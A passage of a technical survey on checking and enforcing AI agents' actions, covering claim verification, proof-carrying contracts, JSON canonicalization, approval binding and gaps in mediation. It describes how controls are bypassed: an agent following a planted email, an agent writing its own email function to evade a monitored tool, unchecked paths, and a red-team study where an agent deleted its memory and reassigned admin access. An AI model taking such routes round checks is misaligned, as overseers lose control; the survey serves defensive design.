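| This running agent holds the registered key | The payment service, by sending a fresh challenge | Whether anyone gave the agent authority to pay |
| The delegation covers a $500 payment | The payment service, using the delegator's key | Whether the agent presenting the delegation is its rightful holder |
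| The finance director approved this payment | A verifier with the director's public key | Which agent later made the payment |
| The call went to the company's payment tool | The runtime, using its list of tools | Whether the delegation covered that tool |
| The payment ran | An auditor, using the bank's record | Whether anyone authorised it beforehand |

For each claim, Bu asks protocol authors to state who verifies it, what it applies to, how the verifier knows the claim is current, and what happens if the check fails. They should also define an accepted result, which is the limited conclusion an application may draw from a successful check. For example, confirming that an agent holds a key does not allow the application to conclude that a human has approved the action.

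Several of Bu's rules apply to action records. If a signed token states that a person was present, the signature proves only that someone made the statement. To accept that the person was present, the verifier needs evidence from a measurement of presence. A signature that an auditor checks offline may be authentic even though the signer has since revoked the authority. The verifier must not treat a result such as "indeterminate" as "allow" unless a stated policy provides for it. Bu counts a check as implemented only if the software accepts a good example and rejects a bad one.

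A complete row has 19 fields, which many small projects will not fill in for every claim. Even a carefully completed row establishes nothing by itself, since the verifier it lists may do its job badly. But the method would have exposed PIC's early weakness, because the row for the trust label would have listed the agent as the only party vouching for it.

### Claims that a database can check

*No Trace, No Claim* (Zhang, 2026) measures how well a program can check claims against evidence when agents answer questions from a database. In one failure during development, a query had 343 results, but the database returned only the first 100 and marked the list as incomplete. The model ignored the mark, counted the returned results correctly, and reported 100 accounts. The answer was false even though every value in it matched the evidence.

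Zhang's system, TGMS, uses two contracts. The plan contract, which applies before anything runs, lets the agent use only registered operations and refer only to result fields that those operations return. Early models often invented fields. Under the evidence contract, which applies afterwards, each result has a hash and a description that includes the state of the database and whether the returned list is complete. If a list is incomplete, so is everything the agent computes from it. A program then checks each claim against the results it cites and removes unsupported claims.

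In 282 test runs without this filter, the system gave 220 answers, and 21 of them contained an unsupported claim of a type the filter covers. With the filter, it gave 199 answers, and none contained such a claim. Overall accuracy fell by about one percentage point, to 40.8%. Just over half of the answers that passed the filter were correct. The others made claims that followed from their evidence but didn't answer the question properly. Zhang points out that an agent can choose a permitted plan that answers the wrong question and then report the result faithfully.

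Zhang also planted errors to test the checker. It caught all 500 false counts and identifiers and all 60 values from the wrong state of the database, and it raised no false alarms on 87 clean answers. But it caught none of the 100 answers that left out valid items. The checker can confirm that an item belongs on a list by finding it in the evidence, but it needs the whole result to confirm that the list is complete. The same problem would arise if a payment agent read one page of the payment history and claimed that nobody had paid invoice 123.

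The checks are fast, taking about 4 milliseconds for a plan and 3 for the claims. Coverage is the larger problem. When four students who hadn't seen the system wrote 110 questions for it, its operations could express only 10. The approach also depends on the database to report whether a result is complete, because software outside the database can't determine this on its own.

### A proof with every call

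In *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) ask the agent for a mathematical proof instead of a statement the verifier has to trust. They distinguish this from Wang's Proof-Carrying Agent Actions, where "proof" means a collection of evidence such as approvals. In their system, the parties write a contract that says what must stay true. A program called the Airlock works out what the agent has to prove for each call, checks the proof, and runs the call only if the proof is correct.

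Let C(s) mean that state s satisfies the contract, and let D(i, s, s′) mean that a tool with input i, starting from s, can pass through s′. The agent may see only part of the state, called the view v. In the basic case, it has to prove two things for every active state s that satisfies C(s) and matches v:

- There is at least one s′ with D(i, s, s′).
- Every s′ with D(i, s, s′) satisfies C(s′).

The first condition excludes calls that the tool's model doesn't describe. Without it, such a call would pass automatically, because there would be no outcomes to check. The second condition covers every outcome that the model allows, including those the agent can't predict. A longer version of the requirement also covers changes that may occur while the agent prepares its proof.

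In the running example, a travel agency's agent books a trip for a family. It may commit at most €2,000, book only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7, and send the passport only to the consulate. The agent first tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission. The hotel has no rating, so no valid proof exists and the Airlock rejects the call. A language model that both parties chose in advance then rates the hotel 5, and asking again returns the recorded rating. Later, the agent follows a planted email and tries to send the passport to another address. The Airlock rejects that call too, and in neither case does it have to detect the agent's motive or the attack. After a €900 booking, the agent could prove that a second booking capped at €1,000 stays within the budget, but not one capped at €1,200.

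The guarantee holds for any agent, including a malicious one, under seven assumptions:

1. The proof checker accepts only valid proofs.
2. The tool models include everything the real tools can do to the state.
3. The contract starts in a permitted state, and the Airlock's own automatic steps keep it there.
4. The Airlock runs as specified.
5. The recorded state stays a true description of the world.
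6. The contract's conditions are enough to give the protection the parties want.
7. The agent can act only through the Airlock.

The first four are enough to prove that the recorded state always satisfies the contract. The fifth and sixth extend the result to the real world, and the seventh lets the parties justify the tool models once for all agents. None of them requires an honest agent, but the verifier must still trust the tools and the records. If a hotel charges a fee that its model leaves out, the agent can submit a correct proof and still exceed the budget. A hotel could also write its description to win a high rating from the language model. If the contract requires a flight and a hotel but not matching dates, the agent can satisfy it with a useless trip.

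Ciliberto and colleagues have formalised the framework in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. This supports the reasoning from the assumptions to the guarantee, but does not test the framework with working agents. They leave open for future work whether agents can find the proofs in time, whether contracts capture what people want, and what resources the whole arrangement requires. They note that a test with working agents would have to count completed tasks as well as violations, because a system that rejects every call never breaks a contract.

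## Whether the same record means the same thing in two runtimes

An accurate proposal can still get different verdicts from different verifiers. Suppose a company moves its bill-paying agent to another runtime and keeps the same policy. The new runtime may write the same payment as a different sequence of bytes, so the finance director's signature no longer verifies. It may omit a field that the policy needs, or add one that the verifier doesn't recognise. Or both runtimes may fill in the same fields accurately but use the same words with different meanings.

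A common format therefore needs agreement on bytes, fields and meaning. Developers can specify and test agreement on bytes quite precisely, and most of the published work is about that. Agreement on meaning is much harder to test, and a disagreement there can let a harmful action through.

### One payment, two hashes

These records mostly use JSON, a text format that allows several ways of writing the same data. Here two programs describe a payment of $500 to a supplier called Acme:

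```
Program A:  {"recipient":"Acme","amount":500}
Program B:  {"amount": 500.0, "recipient": "Acme"}
```

Program A's version has 33 bytes and program B's has 38, in a different order, so their SHA-256 hashes differ. If the finance director signs the first version and program B rewrites the record before checking the signature, the check fails. NORA Foundation's *Canonicalization (RFC 8785 JCS)* points out that the recipient can't distinguish this rewrite from tampering.

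Canonicalization solves the problem by giving equal data exactly one sequence of bytes. The usual rules are those of RFC 8785, the RFC Editor's *JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)*, which is an informational document and not an official internet standard. Each program applies them before it computes a hash:

1. Remove the spaces between items.
2. Sort the keys, which puts `amount` before `recipient`.
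3. Write each number as JavaScript would, so `500.0` becomes `500`.
4. Encode the text as UTF-8, a standard way of turning characters into bytes.

Both programs now have the same 33 bytes and get the same hash:

```
{"amount":500,"recipient":"Acme"}
```

The two programs can still store and send their own versions of the record, because they need the canonical version only for hashing and signing. The rules also preserve real differences in the data. If a third program writes the amount as the text `"500.00"`, or as 50000 cents, its hash will differ even though the payment is the same.

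### Traps in PIC's byte rules

PIC's version of these rules, PIC-CJSON/1.0, builds on RFC 8785 and adds a few of its own. The project froze it in v0.8.0. Developers can easily get several of its details wrong.

The sorting rule depends on UTF-16, an encoding that stores most characters as one 16-bit number and emoji as two. Suppose a record uses the full-width yen sign ￥ and the banknote emoji 💴 as keys. Sorted by Unicode number, ￥ (FFE5) comes before 💴 (1F4B4). In UTF-16, the emoji becomes D83D followed by DCB4, and D83D is smaller than FFE5, so the emoji comes first. Python's built-in sort uses Unicode numbers, so it puts these keys in the wrong order. NORA Foundation calls the sorting rule the one that implementers break most often. Ordinary English keys sort the same way under both methods, so a developer who tests only those won't notice the mistake.

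Two runtimes can also write the same number differently. Python's standard JSON writer turns a price of 0.00001 dollars per token into `1e-05`, while JavaScript writes `0.00001`. The arithmetic can differ too. A program that adds fees of 0.1 and 0.2 gets 0.30000000000000004, and canonicalization does not round that to 0.3. A format can avoid both problems by writing money as decimal text, as Schrock's payment type does.

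PIC has a separate rule for the intent and hashes its raw text. The text `Pay invoice 123` is 15 bytes, but as a JSON value it has quotation marks around it and takes 17 bytes, so its hash is different. According to the changelog, PIC Standard provides a separate function for the intent so that developers don't canonicalize it by mistake.

Mistakes of this kind usually block a valid payment, which is inconvenient but safe. A more dangerous mistake is to produce the same bytes for two different actions. JavaScript's number format is exact for whole numbers only up to 2^53 − 1, or 9,007,199,254,740,991. If one transfer has the number 9007199254740992 and another has 9007199254740993, JavaScript reads both as 9007199254740992, and an approval for one would match the other. PIC's reference code rejects whole numbers outside the safe range, so account and transfer numbers that are too long must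 be written as text.

A repeated key is dangerous for a similar reason. Some JSON parsers keep the first value in `{"amount":500,"amount":5000}` and others keep the last, so the verifier could approve $500 while the tool pays $5,000. The Docs.rs documentation for *vr-jcs 0.3.0*, a Rust library for RFC 8785, lists rejecting repeated keys among the rules that affect compatibility. PIC's `canonicalize` function receives data that a parser has already read, and by then the first amount may be gone, so the parser has to reject the record.

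### A hash of four fields

Programs that agree on bytes also have to agree on which data to hash. Etcheverry and Ives (2026), in *Action Reference*, use only four fields, so that an auditor or another company can compute an action's identifier without asking the operator for it. For the bill-paying agent, the fields might be:

```json
{
  "action_type": "payment.send",
  "agent_id": "billing-agent-7",
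  "scope": "invoice-123",
  "timestamp": "2026-10-05T09:30:00.000Z"
}
```

The action reference is the SHA-256 hash of the canonical form of these fields. The timestamps `09:30:00Z`, `09:30:00.000Z` and `09:30:00.000+00:00` all describe the same instant but give different hashes, so the draft accepts only the second form, with exactly three decimal places and a final `Z`. If an agent passes the work to a second agent, which passes it to a third that makes the payment, `agent_id` must name the third.

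The four fields in the action reference include neither the amount nor the recipient, so payments of $500 and $5,000 would have the same reference if those fields matched. The draft uses two other hashes, one for the arguments the agent proposed and one for the arguments the runtime sent to the tool, so an auditor can detect a change between them. A separate identifier ties the action to a particular authorisation decision. The reference can't prevent an attacker from submitting the same action twice, because the same four values always give the same hash. Etcheverry and Ives therefore require the authorisation identifier and a signature to protect against reuse.

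A hash can cover more of the action. One design from Ethereum Improvement Proposals, the proposed standards for the Ethereum blockchain, hashes seven values in a fixed order. They include the call's target, the amount of money, a hash of the call's data and a counter that rises with each action. Changing the amount changes the hash, as does attempting the same payment again. This design is less flexible because both sides have to encode exactly the same seven values, and any change to the encoding invalidates existing proofs.

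Etcheverry and Ives also claim that separate systems can compute the same reference without coordination. This is true only if the systems already have the same four values. A payment service whose clock is one millisecond behind gets a different hash, and so does one that calls the action `money.transfer`. In practice, one program has to choose the values and pass them on, and the draft assigns this to the authorisation gate, the component that applies the policy.

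Mih and Sokolov (2026), in *Canonical Payload Binding*, state the general rule that two hashes are comparable only if both sides have established which fields they hashed, which they left out, how they canonicalized the data and how they wrote the result. Without that information, a mismatch doesn't prove that the actions differ, and different actions may still match because the hash leaves out the part that changed.

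### New versions and unknown fields

Formats change as developers find cases they had missed, so a record should state which version it follows. A version number is useful only if the rules it refers to stay fixed. The `PIC/1.0` label in PIC Standard covers only the proposal format, so an auditor who wants to repeat a decision also needs the software version and its settings, including whether strict mode was on.

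In ACS, the version appears in the manifest, but the five-part policy input that Microsoft describes has no field for it. If a host renames `approval_status` to `approval` in its snapshots, the policy writer gets no warning from the standard part of the input.

Suppose version 1.0 of a common format can describe deleting a folder only if the folder is empty. Version 1.1 adds a field, `recursive`, for deleting a folder with everything in it. A verifier written for version 1.0 receives this record:

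```json
{"version": "1.1", "action": "delete_folder",
 "path": "/reports", "recursive": true}
```

If the verifier ignores the unknown field, it reads the action as a request to delete an empty folder and allows it. The runtime understands the field and deletes every report. Ignoring unknown fields is normal on the web, where an old browser can skip a feature and still show the page. But a safety check that ignores a field may miss the only dangerous part of the action.

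A format could require verifiers to reject every unknown field. Mih and Sokolov do this for their list of up to 64 references to outside documents. Each reference has four permitted keys, and a fifth key in any of them makes the whole list malformed. This is safe, but every older verifier would reject a record with even a harmless addition, such as a label for displaying the record in a log.

A more flexible format could have both required and optional extensions. A verifier would have to reject a record if it didn't understand a required extension, but could ignore an optional one. Kroehl's envelope does this with a `required` flag on each limit, which works because the issuer sets the flag and signs the envelope. If the agent writes the proposal, however, an attacker who controlled the agent could mark `recursive` as optional. Each extension's specification, rather than the record, should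 therefore state whether it is required. A verifier also needs to reject records below a minimum version, or an attacker could label a record with an old version that has weaker checks.

A missing field can be as ambiguous as an unknown one. An empty `approvers` list might mean that nobody approved the payment, while a record without the field might mean that the runtime doesn't track approvals. `jcs-n`, an earlier canonicalization rule in Mih and Sokolov's draft, removed empty and null fields before hashing, so these two records would have had the same hash. Mih and Sokolov withdrew the rule in August 2026, after finding that only the reference implementation used it. Of 203 records they examined, 191 had the same bytes with or without it, and the other 12 were early experiments. The name `jcs-n` permanently keeps its original meaning, because old records would fail under a new definition,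 and new records must use another rule.

Etcheverry and Ives show how a format can define what a missing field means. Their receipts have an optional field for the time of the last check that the agent's credentials had not been revoked. A receipt without this field is still valid, but an auditor who needs to know how recent the check was should treat the receipt as inconclusive.

### One deletion, several impact classes

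Two valid records with the same fields can still lead to opposite verdicts. Suppose the stranger on Slack now asks an agent to delete a former customer's record. One team has written an adapter for a coding agent and another for a hosted platform, and each adapter has to choose an impact class for the deletion. PIC Standard's labels include `write`, `irreversible` and `privacy`, and a developer could honestly choose any of the three.

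| The developer's reasoning | Impact class | Does PIC require trusted evidence? | Verdict with only the Slack message as support |
|---|---|---|---|
| The command changes a database | `write` | No | Allow |
| Nobody can restore the record | `irreversible` | Yes | Block |
| The record contains personal data | `privacy` | Yes | Block |

The first adapter lets the deletion through and the others stop it, even though the policy, verifier and customer record are the same. A signature on the proposal wouldn't help, because it would protect whichever label the adapter had chosen.

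Even `irreversible` needs a definition that specifies who must be able to undo the action, by when, and how much they must recover. If a storage service keeps deleted files for 30 days, an administrator can reverse a deletion during that time, but an employee who can't open the archive may never be able to. A company with nightly backups could restore a customer's record but lose the changes made since the last backup.

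PIC's `impact` field also holds only one class, and this deletion may fit both `privacy` and `irreversible`. The choice doesn't affect PIC's central rule, but it would matter to a company that sends privacy cases to its data protection officer and irreversible ones to an engineer.

PIC Standard also leaves its list of classes unfinished, ending it with an ellipsis and inviting enterprise architects to define classes for their fields. A hospital could add a class for changes to a patient's treatment, which `privacy` doesn't cover well. But another company's verifier would reject the new class as unknown unless its operator mapped it to an existing one, which might lose the distinction the hospital wanted.

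A safer format would record the facts behind the label, such as whether a backup exists, who can restore it and whether the data is personal. Each company's policy could then derive the label from the same facts. This moves work to the adapters, which would have to find the backup settings instead of filling in one word. For a common tool like a database, the operator can do this once. For a shell command, the adapter may be unable to determine some facts, and should then report them as unknown.

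### One email at two levels of detail

Runtimes also differ in how much of an action their records describe. Suppose the email agent proposes sending a price list to the buyer at another firm. In one runtime, the tool takes an address, so the record contains `"to": "buyer@other-firm.example"`. In another, the tool replies to an existing conversation, so the record contains only `"thread_id": "4471"` and the text. The buyer is in that conversation and will receive the same email.

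A company can write the rule against outside recipients in two ways. It can allow an email only if the address belongs to the company, or it can deny an email if the address belongs to an outsider and allow everything else.

| What the record contains | Rule that allows only company addresses | Rule that denies outside addresses |
|---|---|---|
| The buyer's address | Deny | Deny |
| A conversation number, with the buyer in the conversation | Deny | Allow |
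| A conversation number, with only colleagues in the conversation | Deny | Allow |

The two rules agree when the address is present. When it is missing, the first rule also blocks harmless replies to colleagues, and the second lets the price list go to the buyer. The team might have tested either rule thoroughly on the first runtime without seeing a mistake.

Two runtimes might both include a `to` field in their records but define it differently. For example, the address `sales@company.example` looks internal, but it could be a mailing list that includes the buyer. One adapter might record the address as the agent wrote it, while another might look up the list's members and record everyone who will receive the email.

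Canonicalization rules can't settle such questions, and Mih and Sokolov explicitly leave the meaning of a record's fields to whoever defines each record type. ACS doesn't settle them either, because the host decides what the snapshot contains. To use one rule with both email tools, someone has to define a list of final recipients and write code to fill it in for each tool.

### What the published tests compare

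PIC v0.8.0 came with 13 conformance vectors, which are published inputs with their required outputs. Nine cover canonicalization, including the order of emoji keys, and one of these tests 11 ways of writing a number. The other four are complete proposals for the verifier, which must allow two and block two with specific error codes. The vectors are written in JSON, so a developer in any language can use them.

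So far only the Python verifier has had to pass them. The changelog lists the TypeScript and Go versions as postponed, and PIC has not documented a release of the TypeScript verifier since. PIC Standard's OpenSSF self-assessment, last updated in June 2026, still lists that verifier as future work for v0.9.0, followed by tests that compare the verifiers on many inputs. PIC has TypeScript and Go code for the agent runtime OpenClaw and the workflow system Cordum, but these integrations send proposals to the Python verifier over HTTP and use its result.

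PIC's other tests check the Python code against itself. One set runs six example proposals with strict mode on and off and with the evidence check on and off, 24 combinations in all, and confirms that a new release gives the same verdicts as v0.8.0. This protects users from accidental changes between releases, but it can't reveal a passage in the specification that a second developer would read differently. A TypeScript verifier by the same maintainer would be a weaker test than one by an outsider, because the maintainer may make the same unwritten assumptions in both programs.

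Microsoft's demonstration for ACS has a similar limit. A Python program and a Node program give the same denial for the same email, but Microsoft explains that both SDKs load the same native core, the compiled code that evaluates the policy. The result shows that the two SDKs pass the data to the core correctly. A mistake in the core would appear in both verdicts, so their agreement doesn't show that independent implementations would agree. Microsoft also requires its .NET and Rust SDKs to return identical verdicts in shared tests, but it doesn't explain in the announcement how much code those two share with the others.

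For a company that uses only Microsoft's SDKs, a shared core helps because it leaves fewer ways for the SDKs to handle the same record differently. PIC's HTTP service offers the same advantage to programs in other languages. Independent implementations matter when a second vendor writes its own verifier from the specification, as vendors would for a real standard.

The evidence for agreement on bytes alone is somewhat better. The test suite for the action reference includes checking programs in Python and JavaScript, and its authors report that both produce identical bytes. Mih and Sokolov report that independent implementations used the construction behind their draft at an IETF hackathon. These tests concern hashes and references, so they don't show whether two developers would choose the same impact class.

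The tests for PIC and ACS also start too late to cover the deletion or the email. PIC's verifier vectors start with a finished proposal, and Microsoft's shared tests start with a finished snapshot. By then, an adapter has already set the impact class or determined whether the recipients are listed. To test whether records mean the same thing, testers would start with one real action, such as deleting a particular test record, and run it through two runtimes whose adapters came from different teams. They would then compare the two common records field by field before comparing the verdicts.

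### What a standard must fix

- **Bytes.** It needs one canonicalization scheme, with explicit rules for repeated keys, large numbers and any text that programs hash without converting it to JSON.
- **Coverage of each hash.** It has to list the fields that go into each hash. A hash that identifies an approved payment should cover the amount, currency and recipient, or the verifier should check a second hash that does.
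- **Units.** Money should be decimal text with a currency code, and times should have a fixed format and precision.
- **Versions.** Every record should state its version, and a verifier should reject versions it doesn't know or no longer accepts. A published version should never change its meaning.
- **Unknown fields.** A verifier should reject a record with an unknown field unless the specification, and not the agent, has marked the field as safe to ignore.
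- **Missing information.** The format needs different values for "none", "unknown" and "not applicable", and a rule for the verdict when an important fact is unknown.
- **Impact.** Each class needs a definition based on facts that an adapter can check, such as who can restore deleted data and by when. An action should be able to have more than one class.
- **Detail.** For each common type of action, the standard should set the minimum facts that an adapter must supply. For an email, these would include everyone who will receive it, after the adapter has looked up conversations and mailing lists.
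- **Tests.** The published tests should start from the native events of several runtimes and include the expected common record as well as the verdict. At least two teams should pass them with verifiers and adapters that share no code.

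## Whether a common check can stop an action in every runtime

Suppose two runtimes describe the same email in identical records, and the verifier returns `deny` for both. One runtime holds the email until the verdict arrives, so it never sends the email. The other produced its record from a log after sending the email, so the verdict comes too late to stop it. A common schema lets the verifier reach the same verdict for both, but only the first runtime can enforce it.

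*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes mediation, which is observing and evaluating an action, from enforcement, which is blocking or changing it. Many runtimes offer both. For example, all the integrations that Uchibeke lists as in production wait for the verdict before the tool runs. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) presents a library that evaluates one policy for several frameworks and translates a denial into a form each framework accepts, such as returning false or raising an error. But some frameworks don't accept a denial before the action, so the library includes a table showing where enforcement is impossible.

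### How Proof-Carrying Agent Actions records the power to stop

Wang's Proof-Carrying Agent Actions (PCAA) describes software that checks whether an action may run, opens a record, notes the assumptions behind the decision, waits for any approval and records the outcome. The portable part of the record, called the action envelope, holds the action's identity and goal, the systems and data the agent may use, the workflow, and the people accountable for the policy and the approval. It can also hold the facts about the destination and account that a bare `git push` omits.

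Two more fields, which PIC proposals lack, give the type of runtime and how PCAA attaches to it. Wang calls the method of attachment the adapter mode and rates how deeply PCAA can intervene in each mode.

| Adapter mode | How PCAA attaches | Depth of intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Inline SDK | Its code runs inside the runtime | Strong |
| Lifecycle hook | The runtime calls it before and after an action | Strong |
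| Session adapter | A local program forwards session and tool events | Moderate |
| Gateway | It sits at an API or protocol boundary | Moderate |
| Bridge | A hosted platform forwards events but keeps control of some of the execution | Selective |
| Observer | It receives receipts or outcomes after execution | Weak |

The envelope also states how enforceable an approval was for the particular action. For the upload of the quarterly report, Wang's four classes would mean:

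- `pre_execution_gate`: PCAA or an attached control program could hold the upload until someone approved it.
- `delegated_runtime_control`: another program close to the runtime enforced the decision, and PCAA kept the record.
- `runtime_controlled`: the upload ran under the runtime's own control, with no firm review gate before it.
- `observe_only`: the evidence arrived after the upload had run or after the agent had abandoned it.

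An auditor who finds an approval in the record can use the class to tell whether a refusal would have prevented the upload. The other schemas could add such a field without adopting the rest of PCAA. But the class is a claim about the integration, so a company should test it by denying a harmless action and confirming that the action doesn't run.

### An experiment with 24 cases and four types of runtime

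Wang tested PCAA on 24 seed cases and replayed each one in a framework SDK, an API gateway, a managed platform and an observer-only integration, which gave 96 traces. The expected outcome was to allow the action in 24 traces, simulate it first in 20, require approval in 28 and block it in 24. Exact accuracy is the share of traces for which a method chose the expected outcome.

| Method | Exact accuracy | Correct traces out of 96 |
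|---|---|---|
| Full PCAA | 1.000 | 96 |
| PCAA without enforceability data | 0.917 | 88 |
| PCAA without data on the external destination | 0.875 | 84 |
| Static rules | 0.583 | 56 |
| Scalar heuristic, which gives each action a single score | 0.375 | 36 |

The static rules caught every severe case, but only 40% of their blocks were correct. Of the scalar heuristic's blocks, 18% were correct.

The tests that removed parts of PCAA are more informative than its perfect score. Without destination data, PCAA got 12 traces wrong and sent 12 fewer for approval, so the errors were probably risky actions that skipped review. Without enforceability data, it got eight wrong and sent eight more for approval, which suggests that it sent reviewers cases that needed a different outcome. When Wang removed the hashes and attestations that protect the record, the verdicts stayed the same, but the share of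 traces with a complete proof fell from 1.000 to 0.708.

Receipt completeness is the share of expected receipts that the runtimes supplied. Under PCAA, a receipt may be expected before the user's input, before the tool call, after the tool call and before the output. A runtime that supplies two of four expected receipts scores 0.5. The score for the whole test was 0.516. Wang attributes the missing receipts to the weaker runtimes, which the test included on purpose.

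These results all come from one company's system. Wang, of Ond Holdings, published the totals but withheld the cases, the thresholds, the heuristic's weights and some of the routing rules, so outsiders can't check whether the comparison was fair. PCAA was built to reproduce the test's categories, and Wang acknowledges that its perfect score reflects this close fit and doesn't show how it would perform elsewhere. The 96 traces are also weaker evidence than 96 independent cases would be, because three seed cases that failed in all four runtimes would account for all 12 errors. The test left out runtimes with tool hooks, the family that includes coding agents.

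More importantly for enforcement, accuracy measures whether the verdict was correct, not whether the check stopped the action. If each seed case has the same expected outcome in all four runtimes, which would fit the totals, then six of the 24 correct blocks came from the observer-only integration. That integration receives its evidence after the action has run, so those verdicts could be correct without preventing anything.

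### A pause that holds only one of two actions

A runtime that can block an action before execution may still stop less than its operator expects. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested the approval, cancellation and timeout controls of six open-source frameworks. The main tests used no language model, so the results reflect the frameworks alone. None of the six fully provided the behavior its controls implied.

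Five of the frameworks can ask for approval before an action, but in all five, the pause held the action that needed approval and let another action in the same step go ahead. Suppose that in one step an agent requests a refund, which needs approval, and an email telling the customer about it, which doesn't. The email goes out while the refund waits, so if the manager rejects the refund, the customer will already have the email. The record could correctly class the refund as `pre_execution_gate` without showing the manager that the email was already on its way.

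The problem occurs only when the model requests both actions together. In Khan's tests with live models, it occurred in 215 of 1,200 runs. It didn't occur in more natural customer-service tasks, where models made their changes one at a time. Khan describes a mismatch between what the controls appear to do and what they actually do, and leaves it to the frameworks' maintainers to say whether each case is a bug. The paper is a preprint by a single independent researcher.

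### Three acceptable purchases that break a limit

Being able to stop any call doesn't help when no single call is objectionable. *Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) describes a purchasing agent that may spend up to $100 at a time without approval and up to $250 a day. The agent makes three purchases of $90, each within the $100 limit, but the $270 total exceeds the daily limit.

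| Purchase | Amount | Within the $100 limit? | Total for the day | Within the $250 limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $90 | Yes | $90 | Yes |
| 2 | $90 | Yes | $180 | Yes |
| 3 | $90 | Yes | $270 | No |

A verifier that sees one proposal at a time allows all three purchases. Making it more accurate wouldn't help, because the third proposal doesn't include the first two purchases.

Harm can also come from a combination of steps, rather than from amounts that add up. In AARM's example, an agent reads customer data and then emails a partner, and neither step is objectionable on its own. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) point out in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* that asking a person to approve the last step doesn't fully solve this problem, because the earlier steps may already have broken a rule.

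The usual response is to give the verifier the session's history, as AARM requires. Kaptein and colleagues define a policy as a function that takes the agent's identity, its steps so far, the proposed next step and the state of the organisation, and returns the probability that the next step would break a rule. For the third purchase, the verifier adds $90 to the $180 already spent, gets $270 and blocks the purchase before the agent pays.

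The verifier has to reserve the money when it allows a purchase, without waiting for the payment to finish. Otherwise, if the second and third proposals arrive together, it could compare each with a total of $90, calculate that each would bring the total to $180, and allow both. The total also has to cover the company's whole budget, because an agent that makes two purchases in one runtime and the third in another would stay under $250 in each session. A common schema helps because a single ledger can add the purchases only if both runtimes identify the budget and state the amount in the same way.

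Kurady and colleagues recommend recomputing such totals from the original records instead of relying on summaries from earlier steps. They note that this can fail if an earlier step deleted the original record or a tool never sent one. It can also fail if the same buyer appears under two names, because the verifier then keeps two totals, each of which may be within the limit. The paper describes a design for detecting such violations but doesn't measure how many it would catch. Kaptein and colleagues also offer a framework but report no experiment.

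### Conditions that change after approval

An approval may be correct when a person gives it but wrong by the time the action runs. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, examined 66 agent tasks with at least two tool calls and judged that in 56 of them, something the agent had checked could change before the agent relied on it. In tests with GPT-4o, combining three defences reduced the share of runs with such a flaw from 12% to 8%. The time between the two related calls fell from 1.77 seconds to 0.08 seconds. According to the review *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (July 2026), a later study found the same weakness in ten open-source browser agents, since a web page can change between the agent's plan and its click.

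The call can also change after it is approved. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) measured whether eight approval mechanisms in agent runtimes tied the approval to the exact call. Three did, one did so partly, and four allowed a different call to run. A verdict of `ask a human` may therefore offer little protection in those four, even if the person reads the request carefully.

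Kodathala and colleagues propose a gateway on a separate machine that the agent can't control. It handles an approval in four steps:

1. The gateway converts the call into a canonical description and hashes it.
2. It shows the user this description on the user's phone. The agent's own explanation appears separately, with a label marking it as untrusted.
3. The phone signs the hash together with a number that the gateway uses only once. The approval also has an expiry time.
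4. The gateway runs the stored call once. If the agent submits different arguments, nothing runs.

The EMILIA drafts tie an approval to one payment in much the same way. *Agenra* (2026), a language for authorising agents' actions, has a similar one-use permit. The agent loses the permit even if the tool fails, so a second attempt needs a new approval. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a runtime that saves the whole call when it pauses and resumes from the saved copy.

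In a test where 15 language models acted as approvers, the models caught 30% of attacks when they read the agent's description of the action and 98% when they read the gateway's. With the gateway's description, they also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of a flaw in the test material. No people took part, so the test doesn't show how well human approvers would do.

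Even when the arguments are fixed, what they refer to can change. Suppose a manager approves an email to the mailing list `sales@company.example`, and a colleague adds an outside buyer to the list before the email goes out. The arguments and their hash are unchanged, but the buyer receives the email. A tool can also change. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) notes that a modified tool may do more than its call suggests, so a monitor's account of the action is reliable only if it covers every effect the tool can have.

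A short expiry leaves less time for such changes, but only a second check at the moment of execution can detect them. *Proof of Execution* (Rhodes and Kang, 2026) requires the agent's authority to be current and unrevoked at each effect, not just at the start of the task. For the mailing list, the approval would also have to include the recipients, and the mail server would have to compare them with the current list before sending.

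### Effects that never reach an interception point

A hook that runs before a tool call can inspect the call, but the call may not reveal everything that follows. *ActPlane* (2026) points out that one tool call can run scripts, contact outside services and change many files. An agent might also get the same result without making the call that the hook checks, and *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) states that a gate can't protect a call that bypasses it. In an example from Kaptein and colleagues, an agent that can write code creates its own function for sending email and so bypasses the email tool that the company monitors.

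The missing property is known in computer security as complete mediation, which means that every access to a protected object must pass through the check that governs it. Ciliberto and colleagues trace it to a 1975 paper by Saltzer and Schroeder. It is difficult to establish even in a system designed for the purpose. *Governed MCP* (2026) withdraws an earlier claim that all 123 paths in its system passed through a check, and discloses six that reach resources without one. *Metis* (2026) concludes that a gate must report which paths it covers. A common action record can't show which paths are covered by itself, because an action that bypasses the check produces no record.

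There may also be no evidence afterwards of whether an agent's rules were in force. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) observes that a coding session can produce a finished code change without loading the company's rules, and that nothing in the change shows whether it loaded them.

Researchers disclosed several unauthorised actions in 2026. In *Agents of Chaos*, a two-week red-team study that Kodathala and colleagues summarise, an agent deleted its own memory and configuration files and reassigned administrative access for someone who wasn't its owner. Khan collected 13 public incidents as evidence that people encounter two of the failures found in the tests: actions that run again when a paused run resumes, and actions that continue after someone has cancelled them. These cases show that the problem occurs in practice, but they don't show how common it is or that a missing interception point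 caused each one.

### Enforcement at the system that owns the resource

A company can put the check at the point where actions take effect, instead of watching every route an agent might take. Rhodes and Kang give only one component the credentials to change anything, and it must record each change before making it. For the quarterly report, the company would remove the repository credentials from the agent's machine and give them to a gateway. A `git push` from the agent's shell would then fail even if no hook detected it, because the repository host would reject the upload. The agent could publish only by asking the gateway, which would apply the company's policy.

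This protection fails if anyone else obtains the credentials. Rhodes and Kang's prototype added about 2.7 milliseconds to each run and rejected every bypassed or altered record in 10,000 trials of each kind. They caution that these results confirm that the mechanism works but don't prove it secure.

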